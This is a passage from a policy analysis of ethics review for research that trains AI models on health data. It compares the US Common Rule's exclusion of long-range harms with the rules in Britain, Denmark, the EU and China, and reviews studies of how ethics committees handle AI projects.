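A strict board would therefore approve the project once satisfied about security. A board that followed SACHRP could also approve it, but require less detailed figures and perhaps a restricted release. The choice of reading mostly affects the conditions a board can impose, and seldom whether the research goes ahead.

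### Benefits to society count, but harms do not

The clause excludes long-range risks but not long-range benefits. A lab can say that its model will help doctors treat future patients, and the board can give it credit for producing important knowledge. If a board member answers that the model may lead doctors to misdiagnose some of those patients, the board is not supposed to count that risk. SACHRP objected in July 2022 that everyone may share in both the benefits and the harms of AI research, but the regulations let boards consider only the benefits.

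The committee found the same imbalance in the rules on consent. Researchers must tell volunteers about benefits "to the subject or to others", but only about foreseeable risks to the volunteers themselves. Someone who gives data to train a model may therefore be told that it could help other patients without being told that it could also be used against people like them.

Strictly speaking, boards credit a project for knowledge, not public benefit. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* stresses this difference and denies that section 46.111(a)(2) contains a public benefit requirement. The distinction hardly helps, because a lab can get credit for important knowledge without showing that the public will gain from it, and the board still cannot count long-range harm against the project.

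A reader commenting on PRIM&R's *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research*, the second part of Hurley's argument, proposed a way around the clause. The reader argued that boards have to judge the importance of the knowledge a study would produce, and that this importance might be negative if people will foreseeably lose benefits or go to prison as a result. This is ingenious, but the clause would have no purpose if boards could count the same harm as a reduction in the importance of the knowledge.

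The imbalance may also change few decisions now, because a board that classes a project as minimal risk has little to weigh against its benefits. It would matter more if boards began to take the risks of releasing a model seriously.

### The case for letting boards weigh these harms

The argument for lifting the bar depends on four claims:

- Some models seriously harm people who are not research subjects.
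- Reviewers can foresee part of this harm before the researchers release the model.
- A board can get researchers to change the project in ways that prevent some of it.
- A fair judgement of research that counts gains to society should also count foreseeable losses.

There is good evidence that such harm occurs. Doerr and Meeder cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used health care algorithm that identified the sickest patients by the cost of their past care. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

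Later use of research data can harm groups too. McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'*, reports that fringe researchers used data from a federally funded study of child development to argue that white people are intellectually superior. The families had been promised that the study would guard the data closely, but the National Institutes of Health failed to protect it. Tighter access controls might have prevented the misuse without any change to the clause.

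Reviewers can foresee some long-range effects but not others. SACHRP defended the clause's boundary by arguing that long-range effects are speculative, and a general model such as Curiosity may have no definite list of uses. Hurley responds by citing Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who described AI as taking data from the past and making a rule for the future. If a hospital undertreated some patients, a reviewer can predict that a model trained on its records will be biased, even without knowing which hospital will use it. Misuse by strangers is harder to predict, but a board doesn't need a rule against considering such harms, because it can give little weight to any it finds too speculative, as it does with unlikely risks to subjects.

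It is less clear that a board is the right body to prevent the harm. SACHRP thought that many foreseeable harms of AI reach far beyond any one institution and that the federal government would handle them better. Leaving them to institutions, it reasoned, could protect some people and not others. It suggested that HHS weigh the benefits and harms to affected groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. Hurley points to existing federal oversight of biological research that others could misuse, and Stanford has set up a separate panel for the social risks of AI research. However, Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* warns of poor communication between separate bodies and uneven application of the rules. It adds that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects even the participants.

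The fairness argument is the easiest to defend. In principle, HHS could also make the rule fair by telling boards to ignore benefits to society. But much research offers its subjects no benefit, and boards could then hardly approve such research if it carried any risk.

Someone who accepts all four claims might still not want boards to have this power, because boards have no democratic mandate. Their members answer to the institution that appointed them, and what they call a harm may be a political opinion. The reader who wanted to treat some knowledge as having negative importance recalled a PRIM&R discussion suggesting that some board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. Staff with the opposite politics could presumably object to research against gun control.

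It is also unclear who could speak for the people at risk. SACHRP discussed Arizona State University's genetic research on samples from the Havasupai, a Native American tribe. Tribes are sovereign and can adapt the Common Rule to their own communities, but most groups have no such authority. Doerr and Meeder point out that a model may also place people in a group they do not identify with, so there may be no community to consult. They want discussions to include people who have experienced group harm, and warn against boards making paternalistic decisions on their behalf.

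One reply is that boards already make value judgements when they decide how important a piece of knowledge is, which a commenter on HHS's proposed regulations complained about. But this may only show that boards already have too much discretion. A more persuasive reply is to limit what they can do with the new power. A board needs much less democratic authority to ask a lab to test its model on minority patients than to forbid the research.

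The same distinction matters for censorship, which is probably the most serious worry. Undark (2025) raises the question of whether scientists should have to show that the benefits of socially sensitive work, such as research on genetic ancestry and intelligence, justify its risks to society. If a board could demand this and refuse permission when unconvinced, it could keep a true but unwelcome finding from ever appearing. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, contend that people can already manipulate boards for ideological purposes. Hurley replies that academic freedom is compatible with asking scientists to think about the consequences of their work and take some responsibility for them. Hurley is right that scientists can be asked to do this, but that does not justify giving boards a veto. Restricting a model's release is a middle course, but scientists without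 access cannot fully check the model.

Morris and colleagues would also expect boards to keep expanding what they review. Morris once asked an Indiana University board for permission to be a subject in his own brain-imaging experiment so that his students could watch. The board approved the request after the term had ended. Later, when he told a Yale board about a new scanner, a reviewer added advice about a different kind of scanner that he had not mentioned. These are anecdotes from people with a grievance, and neither involves long-range effects, but they show how an extra question from a board can take up researchers' time. SACHRP accepted that overreach was a legitimate concern but said it did not justify ignoring harm to non-subjects. Its thresholds were meant to keep the work manageable. It is uncertain whether boards would stick to them, because they already interpret the rule's "should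 not" so differently.

Deleting the clause would achieve less than either side tends to assume. Under the same section, boards compare benefits with risks "to subjects", so they would usually still not count harm to a job applicant whom the alcohol model wrongly flagged. For that harm to count, HHS would also have to change the phrase, or boards would have to go beyond the rule, as SACHRP advised. Even then, boards would not review projects that use de-identified data.

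A more limited change has a better case. HHS could issue guidance that treats releasing a model as part of conducting the research and lets boards require changes to reduce direct and foreseeable harm to anyone from the release. The institution's officials, advised by the board, would still decide whether to refuse research because of its effects on public policy, as the commission proposed in 1978. Some committees abroad already weigh effects on society, so their experience could show whether such a power is workable.

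## What committees review in Britain, Denmark, the European Union and China

Under the Common Rule, few training projects need full review, and boards should ignore long-range effects. Britain and Denmark also keep most research on existing records away from ethics committees. But the second limit is not inherent in ethics review. Britain, Denmark, the European Union and China do not tell reviewers to ignore long-range effects, and the EU and China ask them to consider effects on society.

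Legal texts set out what reviewers may do and which projects fall outside review, but not whether committees use their powers well. For China, a survey gives some idea of how many institutions have a working committee.

### Britain

British rules depend mainly on whether a project involves National Health Service (NHS) patients or their records, and whether the researchers could identify the patients. Under the UK health departments' governance arrangements for research ethics committees, a committee must review research on existing patient information if the information could identify someone, either by itself or combined with other information that the recipient has or is likely to get. This applies regardless of who funds the research, so a company that wants identifiable NHS records has to apply just as a university does.

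The same document exempts research limited to information that staff collected during normal care, as long as the research team cannot identify the patients. A team that trains a model only on de-identified hospital records therefore does not normally need an NHS committee's approval. Depending on its policy, a university may still send the project to its own ethics committee.

The Confidentiality Advisory Group reviews researchers' requests to use identifiable patient records without consent. In England and Wales, section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows exceptions to the duty to keep medical information confidential. The group advises the Health Research Authority, which decides on each research application. It considers whether the use is in the public interest, and whether the researchers could practicably ask for consent or use anonymous data instead. Researchers also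 need an ethics committee's approval to get an exception.

The group has no role if the clinical team removes the identifiers before passing the records on. But an outside company that opens the named notes to remove the names needs a lawful reason to see them and may have to apply for an exception. If a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its own named notes, the Common Rule exempts the project, but in England an ethics committee would have to review it. The hospital's data scientists would probably need an exception too, since they do not treat the patients.

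British committees weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits to participants, science and society. As in the United States, the rules mention society only as a beneficiary. They do not forbid committees to consider wider harm, such as the misuse of a model, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found that committees normally look only at the participants. A committee can refuse or withdraw its approval, and the Health Research Authority can end an exception.

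The government is also working on how to check medical AI once doctors are using it. In October 2026 it accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*. At the same time, the medicines and devices regulator opened applications for a new phase of its testing programme, AI Airlock, which will focus on monitoring devices after they reach the market, something a committee cannot do if it sees only a training plan.

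### Denmark

Denmark has some of the world's most complete population registers, which researchers can link because every resident has a personal number. Under the 2020 consolidated text of the Danish act on ethical review of health research, researchers must submit a study based on these registers to a committee only if it also uses human biological material, such as stored blood.

The act makes an exception for some studies of sensitive data from genome sequencing or medical imaging. These go to the national ethics committee because researchers might discover a serious illness that the person does not know about. That is a good reason for review, but it concerns the individual in the data. A model that predicts illness or death from hospital codes, jobs and incomes could affect many more people without needing committee review.

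Data protection law applies instead. The Danish Data Protection Act lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if the study is of significant importance to society and needs the data. It forbids later use of the data for anything other than research or statistics. This is why the Delphi-2M paper cites data protection law for its Danish data.

The test of importance to society covers only whether the study is valuable enough to justify using the data. Nobody has to weigh that value against possible harm to a group. The institution may have to assess the risks to people's rights before starting, and this could bring up discrimination, but it does the assessment itself and no independent committee has to approve it.

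The ban on other uses could be a stronger protection than anything in the Common Rule, since it would stop an insurer from using the records to set prices. It is less clear whether the ban would stop the insurer from using a model trained on those records. That depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge case by case.

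A Danish committee can refuse a project it reviews or stop it later. For a register study, those powers belong instead to the data protection authority, which can order an institution to stop processing data, and to the register's holder, who can refuse or withdraw access.

### The European Union

The EU has no single research ethics committee, and member states such as Denmark run their own systems. But the European Commission reviews the ethics of projects it funds through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. This review considers effects further in the future than an American board does.

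Every applicant must complete a self-assessment. Under the regulation that set up Horizon Europe, it must cover the foreseeable ethical issues in a project's aims, methods and likely impact. The standard form asks whether the project will develop or use AI. If so, applicants must say whether the system could stigmatize or discriminate against people, and whether it could harm society or the environment, including through plausible unintended uses.

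The Commission then screens the proposals, and independent experts assess those that raise complex or serious issues. They can attach conditions to the grant, such as appointing an ethics adviser or reporting on how the team has tested for bias. The Commission can check on the project while it runs. It must reject or end a project that turns out to be ethically unacceptable.

Someone who applied to Horizon Europe for funding to build the model that predicts alcohol dependence would have to discuss the risk that employers might use it to screen job applicants, because that misuse is plausible. The reviewers could then require restricted release of the model as a condition of the grant.

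But the Commission relies heavily on applicants to identify the problems in their own work, who have an obvious reason to play those problems down. The Commission's leverage comes from the grant, so it has little once the project has ended and none over a company that trains a model with its own money.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, does not fill this gap during training. It exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, so a hospital or company can use it to train a model they plan to sell. The Act's requirements apply later, if the finished product falls into a category it regulates.

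The development exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a company tests a high-risk system on patients before selling it, the Act sets rules for the trial and leaves any national requirement for ethics review in place. This resembles the division of labour for medicines, but it works less well for a model that researchers keep using only for research, because the product rules may never apply to it and a committee may not have reviewed its training either.

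### China's rules

China has the broadest rules of the four. Ten government and scientific bodies, one of them under the Central Military Commission, issued trial measures on science and technology ethics that took effect on 1 December 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures require review of research on people, including research that uses personal information or data, and of work that involves no human subjects but may create ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

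Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up an ethics committee if they work in fields such as medicine or AI and their research involves ethically sensitive areas. A committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. Two-thirds of those present must support a decision.

A second set of measures deals only with AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft in August 2025. The ministry and nine other bodies announced the final version, dated 20 March 2026, in early April. It is in force, although still labelled a trial. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the draft required institutions to set up AI ethics committees "where conditions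 permit". The final text omits those words. An institution that has no committee, or whose committee cannot handle a project, can send the project to an outside service centre.

The AI measures apply to research and development in China that may create risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates them in full. Whether a project needs review does not depend on who funds it or whether its data contain names. A company that trained a model like Curiosity on de-identified records would probably have to apply for review, because a model that forecasts illness can affect health.

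China's health ministry and other agencies issued separate rules in February 2023 that let institutions waive review for some medical research on anonymized data. Research that involves sensitive personal information or commercial interests does not qualify, which should exclude most companies. Such sector rules take precedence over the AI measures if they fit the measures' "spirit", so a university hospital might be able to argue that its project is exempt.

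Applicants have to describe the algorithm, where the data came from, how they will test the model, what product they expect to make and who will use it. They must also assess the risks of the expected applications. The committee then considers, among other things:

- whether the project has social value and its benefits justify its risks
- whether the choice of training data is reasonable and the developers have taken steps against discrimination
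- whether users can control the system and the developers have a plan to monitor it
- whether the developers disclose what the model is for and what could go wrong

These questions concern the finished model as much as the research. A Chinese committee reviewing the alcohol model could ask whether it works equally well for men and women, and refuse approval if nobody had checked. It is less certain that the committee would consider how a hostile employer might use the model, because the measures cover expected applications but, unlike the Horizon Europe form, do not mention plausible misuse.

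The committee must include people with expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An American board has no such obligation. The committee normally has 30 days to approve a project, reject it or send it back for changes. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but in the Chinese text, reprinted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences newsletter *清风物语* (2026), the committee reviews the project again after the changes. It can therefore check whether the developers did what it asked.

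The committee must normally review an approved project again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work. Developers must report changes in the risks. Unlike the Common Rule, the measures don't end these reviews when only data analysis remains, so the measures suit model training better.

### The second review for listed algorithms

Chinese law requires a second review, by outside experts, for three kinds of AI development:

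- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilize the public or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

These were already on the 2023 list, alongside projects such as creating new species. The institution's own committee reviews the project first. A provincial authority or national ministry then organizes a panel of at least five experts, which cannot include members of that committee. Two-thirds of the panel must approve. The institution's committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and must then usually review the project at least every six months.

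The experts examine whether the committee complied with the law and reached a reasonable conclusion. They are also supposed to consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. An expert who wanted to approve a risky but strategically useful project could cite that instruction.

Under the AI measures, a system may not need this second review if the developer already has to register it or get approval for it under other rules, and those rules make ethical compliance a condition. China has such rules for generative AI and recommendation algorithms, so they could exempt a widely used chatbot that might otherwise need the review because of its influence on public opinion. The exemption avoids duplication, but it could remove many of the best-known systems from the list. A hospital model that only estimates a patient's risk might not be on the list at all, since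 a doctor still makes the decision.

The references to public order and social consciousness also show that reviews of effects on society could be used for political ends. The summary in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes one aim of review under the 2025 draft as confirming that a technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". A committee could use the same power to stop a model that discriminates against migrants or one that helps people get around censorship. Opponents of giving American boards wider powers worry about political misuse. The Chinese rules make that worry more concrete, but they do not show that misuse must happen wherever reviewers consider social harm. The Horizon Europe form, for example, includes questions about social harm but does not make loyalty to a party part of the test.

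### How far Chinese institutions comply

*创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) reports a survey of 313 Chinese institutions from May to July 2024, about six months after the general measures took effect. All 53 medical institutions had an ethics committee, as did 87% of universities and 78% of research institutes. Only 17 of the 89 companies had one, and 13 of those committees had fewer than the seven members the measures require.

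The companies gave much more favourable answers when the questions were less specific. Only five of the 89 said they did not actively assess the ethical risks of their work, and 67 said they had a system for monitoring those risks. Most of them must have been doing so without an ethics committee. They may have had other good procedures, but the companies were reporting on themselves, and it is hard to know what each one meant by risk assessment.

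The survey is only indirect evidence about AI developers. The researchers sent it to institutions that had received national grants for biomedical and health research, and respondents usually worked on ethics. The companies surveyed probably have more experience of ethics review than a typical software firm, which suggests that compliance among software firms was even lower. But large AI companies might have done better, because they have more staff and attract more attention from regulators. Some companies without committees may also not have been required to set one up, since the requirement depends on whether their research is sensitive.

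Xia and colleagues found that even existing committees had few members from ethics, law or sociology. In interviews, some institutions complained of inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in the monitoring of approved projects. These problems matter because the Chinese measures give committees much more to do than check a consent form.

The survey also predates the AI measures, and those measures may have changed how companies behave. Soul App, a Chinese social network, set up a committee on AI ethics and governance in June 2026, according to *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) on the news site 澎湃新闻. This is one company's announcement, and it does not show whether the committee has ever refused or changed a project.

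China's government is still building its system for AI ethics review. In May 2026 it launched a pilot programme in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that a vice minister said in August that several cities were being organized to carry out reviews. Two government-linked institutes plan standards for risk assessment, committee procedures and reviewers' skills. Until those standards exist, committees could apply the same broad criteria very differently.

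Better evidence may come from the annual reports that institutions must file on a national platform. Reports for 2026, the first year of the AI measures, are due by 31 March 2027. The reports will be more useful if the government publishes how often committees reject, suspend or change projects, not just how many committees exist.

Developers who skip a required review, or go beyond what a committee approved, can face penalties under China's laws on data, privacy and science. But the institution is mainly responsible for investigating its own violations, and a company that never set up a committee is poorly placed to investigate why it didn't consult one.

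### How the systems compare

| System | What triggers review | Can reviewers weigh effects on society? | Who can stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funding or regulation, and identifiable private information or contact with people; many exemptions | Boards should not count long-range effects as risks | The board or the institution; the funding agency can withdraw support |
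| Britain (NHS) | Use of NHS patients or identifiable records; de-identified care records are usually exempt | No ban, but the focus is on participants | The ethics committee; the Health Research Authority for confidential records used without consent |
| Denmark | Health research on people; register studies only if they use biological material or certain genetic or imaging data | No ban, but the focus is on participants | The committee if it reviews the project; otherwise the data protection authority or the register holder |
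| EU (Horizon Europe) | An application for EU research money | Yes, including plausible misuse | The European Commission, advised by independent experts |
| China | Research on people or their data, or AI work with possible risks to health, public order or other listed interests | Yes, including social value, discrimination and public order | The institution's committee or a service centre; outside experts can block listed projects |

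Britain and Denmark have exemptions similar to the American one for de-identified data. All three systems grew out of concern for research participants, and a patient whom the researchers cannot identify hardly seems to be one. WHO's 2026 report on AI-related health research also treats the gaps as an international problem. It argues that committees' way of working is unsuitable, partly because they examine research too early and because private companies may not submit their projects at all.

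The United States chose to instruct boards to ignore long-range effects. Removing that instruction would not be enough to make boards consider those effects, since British committees have no such instruction and still concentrate on participants. Horizon Europe and China do more to bring such effects into review by requiring applicants to describe a system's likely effects, which gives reviewers specific claims to question.

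The European approach would be easier for the United States to copy because it leaves the judgement to the funder, much as SACHRP suggested. The long-range effects clause governs how boards assess risk, not how agencies choose among grant applications, so an agency could ask about misuse without waiting for a new Common Rule. Privately funded training would still not be covered.

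## Studies of committees reviewing AI research

Even where the rules let a committee ask how a model will affect people, its members have to know what to ask and get a useful answer. Researchers have studied ethics committees for decades, mostly examining how they work and how much they disagree. Much less is known about whether their reviews prevent harm.

### What is known about committees in general

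*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American institutional review boards. The studies described who sat on the boards, how they worked and how much their decisions varied. Abbott and Grady concluded that researchers still needed to find out how well the boards protect research participants.

There is good evidence that boards disagree. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) followed one observational study through review at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky.

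The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research showing that committees differ over which projects need full review, and often do not explain how they judged the risk. Members can disagree even when they share the same guidelines. With social media posts, for example, they differ over whether researchers need consent and how much risk the people who wrote the posts face, partly because some members have more experience of such data than others. Training projects are exposed to the same disagreements, because their review depends heavily on how an institution classifies them at the start.

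Studies of disagreement cannot show which committee was right, though. Even if all 43 sites had approved the study, they might all have missed the same problem.

*Institutional Review Boards*, a 2023 report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, examined how the government oversees these boards. The United States had about 2,300 of them. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, and the Office for Human Research Protections made only three or four routine inspections a year. The auditors recommended that the two agencies look for ways to measure how effectively boards protect people, which suggests that nobody in government was doing so.

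It is hard to measure how well a review protects people because a researcher would need to know what harm the project would have caused without it. This is even harder for training projects. *Ethical AI governance* (Knight, Shibani and Vincent, 2024) points out that committees mostly learn what happened after approval from the researchers' own periodic reports and from participants' complaints. Patients rarely know that their records helped to train a model.

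### What committee members say about AI

The studies of AI review do not measure protection either. They mostly record what people say about it.

Knight and colleagues summarize several earlier studies of committee members. In one survey, respondents from 63 American institutions had mixed opinions on whether boards could assess projects involving data and AI. In a European survey, some members thought the existing guidance was enough, while others wanted more specific help. Swiss committee members admitted in interviews that they lacked expertise in such projects, and some asked for practical procedures rather than more guidelines.

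Several recent studies come from Africa. *Ethical review of AI health research* (2025) examines the experiences of committees in Uganda, and two 2026 papers cover Tanzania and Nigeria.

For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), Haule, Mloka and Aboud interviewed 25 people from 10 health research committees in Tanzania between October 2023 and June 2024. Fifteen were committee members, including five doctors, three lawyers and one information technologist, and the other ten ran the committees' offices. Two-thirds of the members had served for more than five years, but training had concentrated on clinical trials and conventional research ethics.

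One office head said that staff could check that an applicant had filled in the forms, but that "evaluating algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our capacity". Another called it "nearly impossible" to monitor AI projects after approval with the staff and money available. The committees' written procedures did not mention AI, so they had to improvise using general rules.

Many of the problems had little to do with AI. One member said that some applications waited two or three months because the committee was short of money, and another said that it could not meet regularly without funds for members' stipends. Senior officials at one institution sometimes intervened in approvals. AI projects made the existing shortages worse because they needed extra meetings and outside experts, who were not always available. Teaching members about algorithms would be of limited use if the committee did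 not have the money to meet regularly.

In *Ethical oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Nigerian Healthcare*, Olawade, David-Olawade and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten committee members at five public teaching hospitals in southwest Nigeria. All had served for at least three years. One said the team had "little to no knowledge about AI". Another said the committee had not discussed using or adopting AI since they joined. When asked about familiar AI tools, one member mentioned scanners and blood pressure machines with audio recordings, which may not use AI.

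The members did have sensible concerns. One asked whether patients knew that third parties would see their information, and others worried about doctors relying on a faulty system. But the interviews covered AI in healthcare generally, including its cost and its benefits for overworked staff. They show that these members knew little about the technology, and provide only weak evidence of how the members would review a project to train a model.

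Both African studies rely on self-reports, and neither compared them with the committees' decisions. Olawade and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given answers they thought the interviewers would like. People trying to please an interviewer would normally exaggerate their knowledge, so the participants' admissions of ignorance are fairly believable. Complaints about funding deserve more caution, since a committee has an interest in telling researchers that it needs more money.

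The samples are also too small to show how common these problems are. Both teams chose people for their experience, and Haule and colleagues also interviewed whoever was available when access was difficult. The Nigerian hospitals probably had more resources than smaller ones nearby. Ten interviews can't show that most Nigerian committees know little about AI, let alone most committees elsewhere. The studies are better evidence of what can go wrong. The lack of expertise they describe also appears in the Swiss interviews, from a much richer country.

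### A more favourable study from Australia

Knight and colleagues came to a more optimistic conclusion. They searched ethics applications submitted from 2015 onwards to their own institution, the University of Technology Sydney, for AI-related projects. They obtained 11 applications and interviewed five of the applicants, rather than committee members.

The researchers were generally positive. One said the process made them "stop and think a moment" and recommended that companies set up similar committees. The applications drew mainly on Australia's national statement on research ethics, which applies to all human research, and only one participant referred to principles written specifically for AI. Knight and colleagues conclude that existing committees can handle AI research, and that any new guidance should be added to the present system instead of replacing it.

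The study also describes how ethical concerns changed one researcher's data collection. The researcher needed images of a physical space, but the people in it had not agreed to appear. The researcher instead used footage from another source, filtered so that nobody was visible, although the cameras were not where the researcher would have put them.

This is somewhat encouraging, but only two of the five researchers were building AI tools. The others studied topics such as how organizations manage AI or how developers try to avoid bias, mostly by interviewing consenting adults. A committee needs no special knowledge of machine learning to review an interview study. The search could also only find projects that had reached a committee, and the researchers who agreed to talk may have been the ones with good experiences.

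Even these researchers saw limits in the process. One said it did not reflect the implications of AI for society as a whole. Another described the data rules as something to follow, which left no ethical decision to make. Knight and colleagues have reasonable evidence that review can make researchers reflect on their work, but much less evidence that it catches harmful models.

### Academic and corporate committees

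In May 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute held workshops with 42 people from public and private institutions that do AI and data science research. It also interviewed eight experts and reviewed earlier studies.

Academic participants said committees were short of staff and money, and members had too little time to consider every ethical problem an application might raise. They also found it hard to tell whether data were really anonymous. This is a serious weakness, because some committees do not require review if researchers anonymize the data after collecting it.

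Some committees may not realize which problems they are overlooking. The institute cites research by Samuel and colleagues, who found that certain committees treated AI projects mainly as a matter of data privacy and saw no need for technical knowledge of AI. Such a committee might report in a survey that it is confident, but it would probably never ask whether a model works worse for some patients than for others, which the Tanzanian committees knew they could not judge.

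Corporate committees seemed better equipped in some ways. They often considered effects on society as well as on research subjects, and could assign full-time staff to the work. One company's committee reviewed projects at several stages and checked after publication whether the effects it worried about had occurred. Another company gave its researchers a list of public datasets to avoid because of doubts about consent and privacy. For one biomedical project, a company said it had consulted more than 25 experts from different fields.

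But none of the corporate committees the institute spoke to had a lay member or an outside expert. Companies often asked outsiders they consulted to sign confidentiality agreements, which could last indefinitely and carry heavy penalties. Some committees could stop a project, while others could only make recommendations. So a company's committee might spot a problem early but be unable to act on it, and nobody outside the company would know.

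It is hard to say how typical these practices were. Companies publish little about their reviews, so the institute relied largely on what employees told it and could not tell whether other companies also reviewed projects repeatedly. The workshops also took place more than five years ago. According to WHO, many large technology companies have since disbanded their AI ethics teams or given them lower priority.

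### WHO's criticisms

A 2026 WHO report gives the fullest account of why committees struggle with AI research. An expert group wrote it, relying mainly on existing literature, so it adds judgement more than new evidence. It makes four main criticisms.

One problem is that committees review research too early. They are supposed to check on a project again while it is under way, but often lack the resources. This matters more for AI than for most research, because researchers may think of a new use for a dataset long after the committee has approved the original use. Bias may also appear only once there is a model to test.

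Each committee also usually answers to its own institution or country, so a project that uses data from several countries may receive conflicting instructions. Social media research may have no local committee to ask, because a company can study users in dozens of countries without working with a hospital or university in any of them. Requiring approval in every country might be impossible, but approval in only one may leave people elsewhere without a reviewer who understands local risks. WHO suggests joint reviews, and points out that the FDA already lets trials at several sites rely on one central review.

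Private companies might not submit their research for ethics review. Some are not used to doing so, some want to protect trade secrets, and some do work that does not legally count as research on people. Others use an internal committee or pay an outside one, which may itself be a business.

A partnership with a university does not necessarily bring independent review. WHO cites an experiment in which Facebook altered what users saw to test whether this affected the emotions in their own posts. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the study, decided that its review board did not need to assess it because Facebook had already run the experiment and the researchers were only analysing existing data. Facebook said it had reviewed the experiment internally, but no independent committee considered it beforehand. The study did not involve AI, but a company and a university could divide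 the work on a training project in the same way.

WHO's remaining criticism is that committee members, many of them volunteers with other jobs, lack expertise and time. They may not understand the methods, and computer scientists may describe their work in ways that are hard to follow. Under pressure, a committee can reduce its review to checking boxes. WHO thinks committees at institutions that invest heavily in AI research may do better because experts are close at hand, but those experts may be colleagues of the applicant.

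WHO fears that a much wider remit would overwhelm ethics committees, and would prefer them to share the work of review with others, including research funders, journals and data access committees.

### What one committee asked

The WHO report describes a few real reviews, which are in some ways more informative than the interviews because they show what a committee noticed. One committee reviewed a study of whether software could detect depression from a person's voice. The researchers planned to recruit 25 patients aged 13 to 18 from a psychiatric clinic, all with depression or a related disorder. The teenagers would read a neutral text, recite some sentences, talk to an interviewer for two minutes, and describe their day or discuss something that interested them. The researchers said they would anonymize the recordings before a company used machine learning to look for links between features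 of the voice and the patients' diagnoses.

The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, who could use the recordings and for how long, and what would happen to the recordings after training. It also asked whether the company could use the results in other ways, and whether the algorithm would retain data that could indirectly identify a patient. The last question is a good one, but American rules give a board little opportunity to ask it when a project uses de-identified records.

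WHO lists other questions the committee could have raised:

- What evidence supported the idea that a voice can reveal depression?
- Were 25 patients enough, and would the results apply to anyone else?
- How would the researchers make sure that vulnerable teenagers gave informed consent?
- Did the patients understand how the tool worked and what its risks were?

Most of these are ordinary questions about medical research. A member who had never trained a model could ask whether 25 people were enough, or how a depressed 13-year-old would give consent. The committee seems to have focused on the company and the data, perhaps because they were unfamiliar, and paid less attention to questions it could probably judge well.

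Both lists omit two further problems. The first is the promise to anonymize the recordings, which the committee could have challenged because, as WHO says elsewhere in the report, nobody can truly de-identify a voice sample. A teenager describing their day might also mention a school or a friend's name. The second is that every participant already had a diagnosis, so the plan as WHO describes it included no healthy teenagers for comparison. The software might learn to tell one disorder from another, but the researchers could not show that it would pick out a depressed teenager in an ordinary classroom, which was roughly their eventual goal.

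In another case, a university team planned to train a diagnostic tool on 25,000 de-identified microscope images of bacteria and fungi. The committee asked how the researchers would keep doctors from relying on the tool during the study, and what safety standards should apply if hospitals used it later. So at least one committee looked beyond data privacy to how people would use the finished tool. WHO would also have liked the committee to ask whether the tool worked for all patients and how doctors would avoid trusting it too much.

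These examples don't show whether the questions made any difference, because WHO does not report what the researchers answered or whether they changed their plans. WHO also chose the cases to illustrate its argument, so they may not be typical.

### Whether committees can get the expertise they need

Committees could learn about machine learning, as they once had to learn about genetics. Members mostly need to know which claims to doubt, not how to build a model. These claims include a promise that a dataset is anonymous and an accuracy figure that combines adults and children.

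Some teaching material already exists. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners wrote six imaginary research proposals for committees to practise on, and experts at a workshop found them useful for training. WHO offers online courses on research ethics and on AI in health. The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 guidelines include a procedure for reviewing AI studies and a checklist for committees. Olawade and colleagues propose a three-year plan for introducing AI in Nigerian hospitals that starts with lessons for committee members and hospital managers.

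Training seems very likely to help, but none of these studies compares reviews before and after it. A simple, fair test would be to give trained and untrained committees the same proposal with several planted flaws and count how many each finds. This would not measure how well reviews protect people, but it would give better evidence of training's effect than asking members whether they feel prepared.

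Hiring specialists is faster than training everyone. The Tanzanian committees already rely on outside advisers, but arranging their help can delay a decision. A specialist may also see the technical problems more clearly than the human ones. WHO suggests that countries with little AI research set up one national committee for it, or share a regional one with their neighbours. Either committee would make better use of a few experts, but it would be further from the hospitals and patients concerned.

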